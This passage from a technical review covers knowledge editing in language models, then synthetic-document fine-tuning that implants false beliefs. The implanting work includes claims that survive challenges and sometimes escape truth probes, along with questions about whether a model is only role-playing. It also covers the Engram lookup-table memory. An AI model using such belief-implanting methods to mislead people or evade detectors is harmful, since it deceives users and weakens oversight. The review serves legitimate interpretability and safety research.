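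Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built questions that require chains of two to four facts. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. The researchers changed WALL-E's creator to James Watt and moved the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The right answer is then Beijing. Their results for GPT-J were:

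| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chain question answered | Same, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The edited models could usually state each fact in the chain but could rarely combine them. ROME's 7.4% should be compared with the unedited model's 40.5% rather than with 100%, because the unedited model also struggled to combine facts that it could recall individually. GPT-J dates from 2021 and is very weak by current standards, so the drop after editing is more informative than the absolute scores.

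More recent work looks at why the drop happens, and one likely factor is where the edited fact falls in the chain. ROME takes its key from text that names the Space Needle. The question "What currency do people use in the city where the Space Needle stands?" contains the name, so the edited key should appear. If the question instead mentions "the tower that opened for the 1962 World's Fair", the model has to identify the tower internally, and it may do so only in layers after the edited one, where the edit can no longer help. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates these cases in MQuAKE, where the edited fact is the first step in 240 questions and the second in 359.

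### One fact, several routes

On average, ROME's edits worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where GPT stores facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether the pattern held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J got right. Tracing suggested that many of these were stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If location matters, editing a fact should succeed more often in a layer where tracing finds it.

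The tracing results added almost nothing to predictions of how well ROME's edits worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason is that ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. As a possible explanation, they write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

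A successful edit does not show where the original fact was stored. An edit in one layer may simply override information that other layers supply, leaving that information unchanged.

Later work supports the idea that models have more than one way to recall a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only selected layers process the vectors for Merkel's name, and filled the other layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the other layers were not needed. They searched for sets of layers in which every layer was necessary.

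Hochman and colleagues found at least two different sets that worked for most facts, in 80.1% of cases in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. In LLaMA, the first set's processing ended around layer 5 on average, and the alternative's around layer 14. They propose that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary stage in the processing of a name, whether or not the fact is stored there. They do not know whether a model uses the alternative routes without intervention, so the routes may be spare capacity rather than part of normal recall.

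Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, used a different method to find two routes. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films, then ran the original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen positions in the sentence. Swapping weights, unlike overwriting activations, leaves the results of earlier computation in place.

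Using the fine-tuned weights only while the model read the first actor's name was sometimes enough to produce the new co-star. The name's vector then carried the new fact forward to the rest of the sentence. In other cases, using them only at the last position, just before the answer, was enough. Using them at both positions nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere else gave accuracy near zero. Using them only at the last position worked much better in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia. These tests counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens, and they did not include chains of facts.

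ROME makes its edit at the subject's name. If models recall facts from their original training by the same two routes, the last-position route could still supply "Seattle" in questions where the edit at the name has little influence. Nobody has shown this directly for edits like the Space Needle one.

### Different weights for different questions

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, studied whether a model uses the same stored fact however someone asks for it. They compared several formats, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from a list and judging a statement true or false.

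They first followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages of OLMo-3-7B's training. If all formats draw on one store, a fact the model can retrieve in one format should be available in every other format it has learned to handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% of cases for a larger model with 32 billion weights.

Facts that first appeared in a multiple-choice or true-or-false format often failed to appear in other formats, whereas facts that first appeared in an open format spread more reliably. The failure to spread is weaker evidence for separate stores than it looks, because a single faint memory could also produce it. A student may be able to pick Canberra from a list of four cities without being able to name Australia's capital unprompted.

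The experiments on weights address storage more directly. For each combination of a fact and a format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, which selects a small set of neurons and attention heads. The training rewarded masks that met three conditions:

- Switching off the selected parts makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
- When placeholders replace the subject's name in the prompt, restoring the activations of those parts brings the answer back.
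- Neither intervention has much effect on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format.

They found such sets in four models with 7 to 27 billion weights. On the official languages of countries, switching off a set in OLMo-2 7B lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% in the target format and by no more than 8% elsewhere. Restoring the activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholders.

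The formats included two-step questions, which matter most for inference. One asks for the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis. Answering it requires knowing that the oasis is in Egypt, but the weights that the researchers isolated for this question differed from those for the direct question of which country contains the oasis. Questions that used a fact as their second step were the easiest to isolate. They averaged 0.08 on a scale where 0 means that a set of weights affects only its target, compared with 0.25 for true-or-false questions.

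An edit aimed at the direct question could therefore succeed while the model still used the old information to answer the two-step question. Elhelo and colleagues draw this implication for knowledge editing but did not test any editing methods.

The masks do not rule out the possibility that different formats also share some storage, because the method looked for sets that spared other formats. It also stopped the sets for one fact from overlapping, although they barely overlapped without that rule. The results do not show how many copies of a fact a model has. The tests covered simple, well-known facts, such as a country and its capital, and models may store less familiar or more complicated beliefs differently.

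### When storage does part of the reasoning

An experiment with artificial graphs suggests that models do not always store a fact first and reason with it later, as we have assumed so far. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on one large graph in which thousands of separate paths lead out from a central point.

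Some training examples gave the model a point and asked for one of its neighbours, and together these covered every edge. Others gave it the far end of a path and asked for the route there from the centre, and these covered 75% of the paths. The researchers then tested the model on the remaining paths, whose edges it had memorised individually without ever seeing the full routes.

The first step is the hard part because there may be 10,000 ways out of the centre, and the only way to find the right one by following edges is to work backwards from the far end. The model had to give this step without first writing out a chain of thought. On unseen paths in a graph with about 50,000 points, it chose the correct first step with up to 100% accuracy. In an earlier version of the paper, Noroozizadeh and colleagues also reported accuracy on complete routes of 100% for 10,000 paths of length 6 and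 40% for 10,000 paths of length 10, where guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time.

Models trained to solve the same kind of puzzle from a graph in the prompt fail even when the graph is tiny. They learn the later steps easily, by copying the next edge from the prompt, but this leaves almost no useful training signal for the first step. These models are separate from the ones that succeed, and they get a new graph in every example, while the successful models train on a single graph, so the result does not show that the same model can reason about memorised facts but not about facts in its prompt.

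Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success by comparing two ways to store edges. In the first, each point $u$ has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, and a matrix $W$ works as a lookup table:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$$

The score is high only when an edge joins $u$ and $v$, so finding the first step of a long path takes many lookups in a row. In the second, the model arranges the vectors themselves so that points near each other in the graph have similar vectors:

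$$\text{score}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$$

Suppose the far end of a path has the vector $(0.9, 0.1)$, the first point on that path has $(1.0, 0.1)$, and the first point on another path has $(0.1, 1.0)$. The dot products of the far end with the two first points are 0.91 and 0.19, so the model can pick the correct first point with one comparison, even though the two ends of the path never appeared together in its training data.

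The trained models had vectors of this second kind. The pattern appeared even when the researchers trained a model only on edges, not routes. After further training on the first step alone, such a model also did well on unseen paths. When the researchers froze the vectors so that the model could not rearrange them, it failed to learn the task, so the arrangement probably helps produce the answers.

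In this case, part of the reasoning happens during storage. While memorising edges, the model also learns which distant points belong together, and it can use that result to answer later questions. It's hard to distinguish belief content from reasoning ability in such a network, because the vectors contain both the individual facts and some conclusions from combining them.

This would also make editing harder. If someone detached the end of one path and joined it to another, a local edit might make the model report the new edge correctly. But the vectors for nodes beyond the join would still lie close to the old path, so the model might still give the old route. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this kind of storage could limit knowledge editing, but they did not try any edits. Their evidence comes from artificial graphs, and models succeeded on the larger ones only when training included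 each edge in both directions. Results have been mixed for multi-step reasoning in ordinary language when models don't write out the steps.

### Entangled reasoning or an incomplete edit?

Suppose an edited model outputs that the Space Needle is in Paris but that visitors should bring dollars. This could happen because the fact and the reasoning are entangled, as they seem to be in the memorised graph, so changing the fact properly would require reorganising much of what the model has inferred from it. It could also happen because the model reasons normally but uses a copy of the old fact that the edit did not change.

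A third case can look like either of these. Training text often states directly that the Space Needle is in the United States, so the model may never have derived the country from the city. If so, the old currency comes from a separate stored fact that the edit left unchanged, and the error is closer to an incomplete edit than to a failure of reasoning.

Chain of thought helps tell these explanations apart, because it lets a model write down the edited fact and then use it as text. In the MQuAKE tests, it raised ROME's score on GPT-J from 7.4% to 19.9% but did not raise the unedited model's score. This suggests that the edited GPT-J could do some of the reasoning once it had written down the right facts. The evidence is inconsistent, however, because in Vicuna-7B chain of thought raised the scores of the edited and unedited models by about five or six points each.

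Chain of thought may also restore the old fact after an edit. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the weights for a fact in one format, chain of thought recovered much of the lost accuracy. Chain of thought also became more sensitive to damage to the weights for other formats, which suggests that it uses several copies of the fact. If an edit changes only one copy, the model could write "Paris" in one step and rely on "Seattle" in the next.

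Zhong and colleagues also tested MeLLo, a method that does not change the model's weights. It keeps the new facts in an external list, has the model split a question into smaller ones, and checks each provisional answer against the list. It did far better on MQuAKE than the methods that edit weights. Models can therefore reason with new facts that contradict their training, at least when they receive those facts as text. Splitting the question also helps the model reason, so better access to the facts explains only part of MeLLo's advantage.

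For ordinary facts in language models, an incomplete edit is the better-supported explanation, because there is direct evidence that models retrieve a fact by several routes and use different weights for different questions. The clearest evidence that storage and reasoning are entangled comes from artificial graphs. Incomplete editing and entanglement could both contribute to the same failure.

A stronger test would change a fact along every route a model uses to recall it, then check the inferences again. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* goes part of the way by testing redundant edits and edits in different layers. If the inferences recover when an edit reaches more routes, the developer who wants to add an election result mainly needs to teach it more thoroughly, for example with many texts that use the result in different ways. If the inferences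 still fail after the edit has reached every route, entanglement is the more likely cause, and the developer may have to retrain the model on the consequences as well as the fact.

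## Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning can teach a model the election result more thoroughly by training it on thousands of generated texts written as if a claim were true. Unlike ROME or AlphaEdit, this training can change a fact along any route the model uses to recall it. If incomplete editing was the main problem, the model should then draw the right inferences more often.

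In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the method to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. They usually implanted one claim at a time. False claims are useful because a reply usually shows whether the model is using the new claim or what it learned earlier.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The method starts with an account, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The account supplies background, evidence and consequences. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, for example, would a year on Earth still last 365 days? A one-sentence edit leaves this open, but a longer account can answer it. A language model then turns the account into training data in four steps:

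1. It lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
2. It proposes specific documents of each type.
3. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens.
4. It criticises and revises each one.

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction to it:

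$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has few columns and $A$ has few rows. If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, a rank-64 correction contains about one million numbers, compared with 64 million in $W$. Even rank-1 corrections reliably implanted beliefs, although the model had to train on the documents ten times. ROME's edits also have rank 1, but ROME changes only one matrix. Low rank alone therefore does not stop a new fact from spreading to other uses.

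The web texts make the model less likely to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. One of the implanted claims was that the drug Relyvrio had done very well in trials for the nerve disease ALS. When someone asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, a fine-tuned model wrote the trial results into the story. To reduce such mentions further, the researchers put a short tag at the top of every synthetic document and did not train the model to produce the tag. The model still learned the claim but mentioned it unprompted less often when the tag was absent.

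When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original account, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the claim much less in tasks and distant inferences. This supports the idea that many inferences fail after an edit because the model has not learned the fact thoroughly enough. But varied documents can also state more of the consequences outright, leaving less for the model to work out, so the result isn't conclusive.

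### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like a fact from ordinary training. They test three things:

- Generality: whether the model uses the claim in practical tasks, in questions about its consequences, and in rough numerical estimates several steps away from it.
- Robustness: whether the claim survives when the model has to examine it, criticise a text that asserts it, or defend it against another model over four turns of debate.
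- Internal representation: whether the activations for the claim resemble those for true statements, according to linear probes.

The researchers compared synthetic documents with two alternatives, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and AlphaEdit. Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most convincing one. They gave AlphaEdit the false account as a list of single-sentence edits. Another Claude model judged whether each reply fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear replies from the scores.

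Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on generality, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. AlphaEdit was at some disadvantage because it was designed to link one subject to one new answer, and many clauses in a long account don't fit that format. Giving it more rewordings of each clause did not consistently help.

Prompting did much worse on robustness. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, by 52% to 48%, when they had rejected it. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model with the system prompt then gave the true result, but the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, with the same invented percentages.

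A standard probe, trained on unrelated true and false statements, usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. It did so whether the claim was implanted by prompting or by synthetic documents, even though prompted beliefs collapsed when challenged. The standard probe may therefore track what a model is currently set to assert, so its classifications are weak evidence of a lasting belief.

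For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had left alone. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tried it on the last one. Including implanted true claims made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic training. The results for synthetic documents depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with:

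| Grade of claim | Example | Used in tasks and inferences | Held when challenged | Escaped the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | The December 2024 uprising against Assad failed | Yes, but the original model often agreed already | Mostly | All |
| Event before the training data ends | The Kansas amendment passed | Yes | Mostly | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Mostly | None |
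| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Less often in practical tasks | Often not | None |

The good results for later events are less impressive than they look because many of the real events were surprising, so the model's best guess was already the false version, in which nothing much happened. Detection by the stricter probe also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The researchers found that such a probe partly detected whether something seemed normal or surprising, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text did.

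### From a cake recipe to a maintenance budget

One of the false claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, about 100 degrees hotter than usual. A model that had only memorised a sentence could repeat the temperature when asked. The fine-tuned Llama also used it in code for a smart oven, which would look quite unlike a baking textbook.

A question about a bakery's annual maintenance budget is less directly related to the implanted claim. To use the claim, the model has to infer that hotter baking wears ovens out sooner, which raises the yearly cost of replacing them. Suppose an oven costs $20,000 and lasts ten years, or $2,000 a year. If the extra heat shortened its life to eight years, the cost would rise to $2,500 a year. In the example that Slocum and colleagues give, the model did use the implanted temperature in its estimate. It had learned how to estimate costs long before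 it saw the new claim, and it could apply that ability without separate training in bakery accounts.

Some successes on these tests involve less inference, though. Another implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked for the tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and finance, the fine-tuned model cited an invented brain-scan study and an invented hedge fund, both taken from the original account. It estimated $66 million, including $12.7 million of research income, although the question was only about tuition. The model edited with AlphaEdit did not use the claim and gave $23.4 million. The scoring checks whether a reply reflects the implanted claim, so a reply can pass by repeating details from the documents, even if its estimate is poor.

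### Why the inverse-cube law is fragile

Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of distance. After training on documents that replaced the square with a cube, Llama used the new law to solve physics problems, and this even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when asked to criticise a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it correctly identified the law as false.

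A different exponent conflicts with a lot of other knowledge. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius $r$, with an acceleration of $k/r^n$ towards the Sun, the orbital period $T$ follows from

$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{k}{r^n}, \qquad T = \frac{2\pi r}{v} \;\propto\; r^{(n+1)/2}$$

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. With $n = 2$, its year should last $5.2^{1.5} \approx 12$ Earth years, which is correct. With $n = 3$, it would last $5.2^2 \approx 27$. Llama's training data presumably includes the correct figure many times, along with figures for the other planets, the Moon and satellites. The baking temperature conflicts with many recipes, but it has few consequences outside cooking.

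Slocum and colleagues grade both claims as egregious, and the two examples come from different tests, so they don't prove that the cake belief is stronger. The pattern across grades is better evidence. Implanting was more successful when the original model gave more probability to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted success less well.

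This suggests that a model's beliefs are partly interconnected. New content can become part of the model's existing reasoning when few of its other beliefs contradict it. When the new content conflicts with many of them, the model may use it for one kind of question and return to its older beliefs for another.

Repetition in the training data could be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. The inverse-square law appears in many training texts, so the model may have several strong copies of it that the new documents never overwrote. When asked for criticism, the model could then retrieve an old copy directly, without detecting any conflict with planetary orbits. Prior probability doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because facts with many consequences also tend to appear often in training texts. A better test would compare two equally familiar facts, one with many consequences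 and one with hardly any.

### What happens when the model thinks for longer

If a model can derive contradictions from a false belief, more reasoning might lead it back to the truth. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out a chain of thought, using six claims from the three grades other than later events. They asked the model to reason in more steps, analyze more rigorously or simulate thinking for longer, and in some runs they forced it to use an exact number of tokens. In every case they told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable.

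None of these methods consistently weakened the beliefs. In one answer about cakes, the model wrote nearly 1,000 tokens, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. Across the claims, the model switched between the true and false belief during a chain of thought in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the true belief on egregious claims and to the false one on more plausible claims.

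A chain of thought can help only if the model checks its premises as well as drawing conclusions from them. These models mostly reasoned from the implanted claim and explained away whatever didn't fit. This is consistent with belief content changing while reasoning ability stays intact. However, the test stopped at 1,200 tokens, about two pages of text, because the model began repeating itself beyond that. Slocum and colleagues also note that future training might teach models to examine their beliefs better.

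Outside evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the fine-tuned models often abandoned the implanted claim. But a search result that supported the falsehood persuaded the original model about as easily. The models seemed to rely heavily on authoritative text in the prompt, even when it contradicted what they had learned.

### Is the model only playing along?

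A model could answer in these ways while only pretending to believe the claim. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified Llama to pretend that the claims were true. It seemed convinced in ordinary conversation. But in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it stuck to the subtle claims and those about earlier events much less often than the fine-tuned models did. Simple pretence therefore doesn't explain the fine-tuned models' behaviour very well.

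The way training presents a claim still matters. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This weakened egregious beliefs but hardly affected the others. They also trained a model on chats in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer showed the belief. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers, although they did not trace this inside the network.

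*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model with an implanted belief may be role-playing, or that the belief may depend on context. Deciding whether a model has an implanted belief is about as hard as deciding whether it has any other belief. *How Can You Tell If You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* describes models as having "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" instead of crisp beliefs. The gravity example fits that description well, because a yes-or-no answer about whether the model holds the belief would hide the difference between how it calculates and how it criticises a text.

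### Facts that a model recalls but does not use

Later work makes the results on generality look less secure. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes experience at Apollo Research, mainly with the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The models often answered direct questions about an implanted fact correctly, but then carried out a relevant task as if they had never learned it.

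In one of Højmark and Scheurer's illustrations, the documents teach that EU regulators prefer defensive programming, which means writing code that anticipates errors. The model may not use this fact when asked to reorganise a TypeScript program. It works better to use documents about what EU rules require when reorganising TypeScript services. Højmark and Scheurer also dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the ordinary web texts, so that the implanted facts would come up more readily. In several experiments, training on the same documents three times worked better than training once on more documents.

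These results may differ from those of Slocum and colleagues partly because the tasks differ in how strongly they hint at the fact. In one of their tests of the Fibonacci claim, the model has to fix a trading program, and the request almost states the claim by including the detail that traders cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. The TypeScript request contains no such hint, so the model has to recognise for itself that the fact is relevant. Højmark and Scheurer think larger models may do this better.

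Their models also lost some general ability. Between 2% and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's replies trailed off into gibberish, while Kimi K2.5 had almost none. They also tested some of their models on following instructions and on difficult exam questions, and performance dropped. One reader reported avoiding such losses by training Nemotron 3 on synthetic documents before the stage that teaches it to act as an assistant. The losses may therefore depend on when the training happens as well as on what it teaches.

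### Supplying the belief in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues found that prompted beliefs were shallow, but their models had no special training in how to treat such prompts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a tag in its system prompt. In their main version, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 facts, putting a prompt that stated the relevant fact before each document. To keep the model's other answers unchanged, they also included ordinary instructions with an empty tag, an irrelevant fact or no tag.

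The next test used prompts containing claims that the model had never seen in training. A reply counted as belief only if it used the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. The model had learned a general way of treating supplied facts as its own, so its weights did not have to change for each new fact.

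These beliefs were still weaker than those from separate training on a single claim, and the models gave them up more often when a user insisted that reliable sources disagreed. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the trained models acted on about 90% of unseen claims, but at most 20% of the time did they do so without citing the prompt, so they seem to have been mostly following the tag.

Sutradhar and Roger also read the 8B model's activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which words the activity in a middle layer makes more likely in the output. When the tag contained a false claim, the lens showed many words such as "false" and "wrong" in the original model, but almost none in the trained model. An extra round of reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour, made the model cite the prompt less, but it may only have trained the model not to mention the source.

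Training on a single false claim made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river, although their scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same. A narrow change to belief content had affected unrelated beliefs without measurably harming reasoning. The prompt method largely avoided this side effect, but its training data also included true facts and ordinary instructions, which may have protected the model.

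A developer could easily correct a belief in the prompt by changing one line. But putting beliefs in the prompt works worst for facts like the result of an election held after training ended. Because the model has no earlier knowledge of the event, it tends to attribute the result to the prompt. Separate training on documents about the event made the model much more likely to state the result as something it knows.

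## Storing facts in a lookup table outside the main network

ROME and synthetic documents both put new facts into weights that the model also uses for other purposes. A model could instead have a separate place for facts from the start of its training. Engram, which researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026, is one such design. It adds a large table of learned vectors to a transformer, and the last few words of the text determine which rows the model reads. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this conditional memory and the rest of the network the backbone.

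They argue that a model doesn't need to work out the meaning of much ordinary text. Phrases like "by the way" and "the Milky Way" mean much the same wherever they appear, yet a transformer has to rebuild their meaning from individual tokens each time, while a table can supply it in one step.

### Looking up "Princess of Wales"

Suppose a text mentions "Diana, Princess of Wales", and each word is one token. When the model reaches "Wales", Engram works as follows:

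1. It treats tokens that differ only in capitals, spacing or similar details as the same token.
2. It takes the two-token and three-token sequences that end at this point, "of wales" and "princess of wales".
3. It turns each sequence into eight row numbers, using eight fixed arithmetic rules called hash functions, and reads one vector from each row.
4. It joins the sixteen vectors end to end into a single vector $e_t$.
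5. It computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adds that share of the retrieved information to the residual stream.

In a simplified version of step 3, the tokens "princess", "of" and "wales" might have the numbers 17, 4 and 23. One rule might multiply them by 3, 5 and 7, add the results, and keep the remainder after division by 101. The sum is 232 and the remainder is 30, so the model reads row 30. There are far more possible phrases than rows, so other phrases will also lead to row 30. A second rule with different multipliers will probably send those phrases to other rows, so the model can still distinguish them by the full set of vectors.

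The gate compares the retrieved vector with the hidden state $h_t$, which is the vector the backbone has computed so far at this position:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{gated output} = \alpha_t\, W_V e_t$$

$W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, $d$ is the length of $h_t$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its squared entries average 1. Ignoring some learned scale factors, the gate is therefore $\sigma(\sqrt{d}\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. In the main Engram model $d$ is 2,560, so a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of about 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives about 0.07. A slight mismatch with the context is therefore enough to block most of the retrieved vector, as might happen when "Princess of Wales" appears in a list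 of Toronto theatres.

The entry for "princess of wales" is the same whether or not "Diana" came before it, so the rest of the network has to connect the title with the person. The backbone's weights also determine what a retrieved vector does, since the vector passes through $W_K$, $W_V$ and all the later layers. The model therefore can't use the table, though it is a separate component, without a backbone that has learned to use its vectors.

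Cheng and colleagues include pictures of the gate opening at the ends of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great". These pictures are only illustrative, because the model has eight gate values for each token and the researchers displayed the ones that best matched recognisable phrases.

### A comparison at equal size

Cheng and colleagues started from a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many alternative MLP blocks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The baseline had 72 experts per layer. For the Engram version, they cut the number to 55 and used the freed weights for a lookup table of 5.7 billion weights. Both models had 26.7 billion weights in total, used 3.8 billion per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

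| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Without table | With table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| CMMLU | Exam knowledge, in Chinese | 57.9 | 61.9 | +4.0 |
| TriviaQA | Recall of facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |

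The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but its detailed results give 3.0. The larger figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the same test.

In experiments with smaller models, the researchers varied how they divided the spare weights, which are those the model doesn't use for a given token. The best split gave 20 to 25% of them to the table and the rest to experts. In the larger of the two settings, this lowered the loss from the baseline's 1.7248 to 1.7109. With about 60% in the table, the model performed roughly as well as the baseline, and with more than that it did worse. A table can replace some of a network's weights, but the model still needs many weights for computation.

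Cheng and colleagues emphasise that reasoning gained even more than knowledge in examples such as BBH, but this doesn't hold across all their results. The average gain is about 2.6 points on the eight exam and trivia benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, and 2.0 points on the seven benchmarks for code and mathematics. It is surprising that reasoning improved at all, and that simple recall improved so little. The small gain in recall makes more sense given that the baseline had just as many weights and could store facts in its extra experts.

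### Why a table might help with reasoning

Their explanation is that the table saves the early layers work. They reproduce an example from earlier research, in which a tool translated a model's activations at "Wales" into words, layer by layer. In the first two layers, the translation described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a royal title, and only at layer 6 did it identify Diana, Princess of Wales. If a table can supply part of this information at layer 2, the later layers have more room for other work.

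To test this, the researchers turned each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. In the model with the table, Engram, these predictions came close to the final one at earlier layers than in the baseline. They also compared the layers of the two models using centred kernel alignment, the similarity score that Yang used. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the baseline. They concluded that the table in effect makes the network deeper.

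The layer comparison is weaker evidence for better reasoning than that conclusion suggests, because it used the last tokens of names, where a table of phrases should help most. It shows that the model recognises names in earlier layers, but not that it uses the remaining layers for inference.

Tests on long texts are more informative, because they supply the relevant information in the prompt. In one, the model must follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a text of up to 32,000 tokens. Cheng and colleagues compared the baseline with an Engram model whose training they had stopped early, when its loss matched the baseline's. The Engram model scored 87.2% on this task and the baseline 77.0%. On a test of finding several planted items at once, the scores were 97.0% and 84.2%. Stored facts are of little use in either task, so the table must have helped the backbone indirectly.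 The researchers suggest that attention has more capacity for distant text when it doesn't have to piece together nearby phrases.

This complicates the idea of separation. The table and the backbone have different weights, but adding the table changed what the backbone learned to do. A developer who builds a separate store for facts will also change the model's reasoning, which in this case improved.

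### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues next set the table's output to zero in a trained model and left the backbone unchanged. The model kept only 29 to 44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA at 29%, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. This split is much sharper than in OLMo-2, which kept 74 to 86% on closed-book questions after the curvature edit.

The backbone never ran without the table during training, which is a common problem with ablation. The researchers warn that this could add noise to results on tasks that mix several abilities, and they base their conclusions on the two extremes, factual recall and reading comprehension.

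Reading comprehension is an imperfect measure of reasoning. A passage often states the answer, so the model may only have to find the right sentence, whereas a competition maths problem requires it to derive several new results in a row. Reporting scores as a percentage of the original also makes results on multiple-choice tests look better than they are. On RACE-High, a reading benchmark with four options per question, the Engram model normally scores 78.2%. Random guessing would score about 25%, which is 32% of the original score and a larger share than the model retained on TriviaQA.

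The fall in factual recall also has more than one possible explanation. It shows that recall depends on the table, but not whether the table holds the facts or helps the model find them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the model's primary store of factual knowledge. However, the table might only help the model recognise Diana, while MLP layers in the backbone supply the year of her birth. Switching off the table would then stop the model from recalling the year, even though the year was never stored there. Scores on a reading test would fall less, because the model can match the name in the question with the same name in the passage.

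The result is also a single dissociation. A double dissociation would require damaging the backbone in a way that harms reasoning but spares recall. That might be hard in this design, since the backbone has to interpret every vector the table returns.

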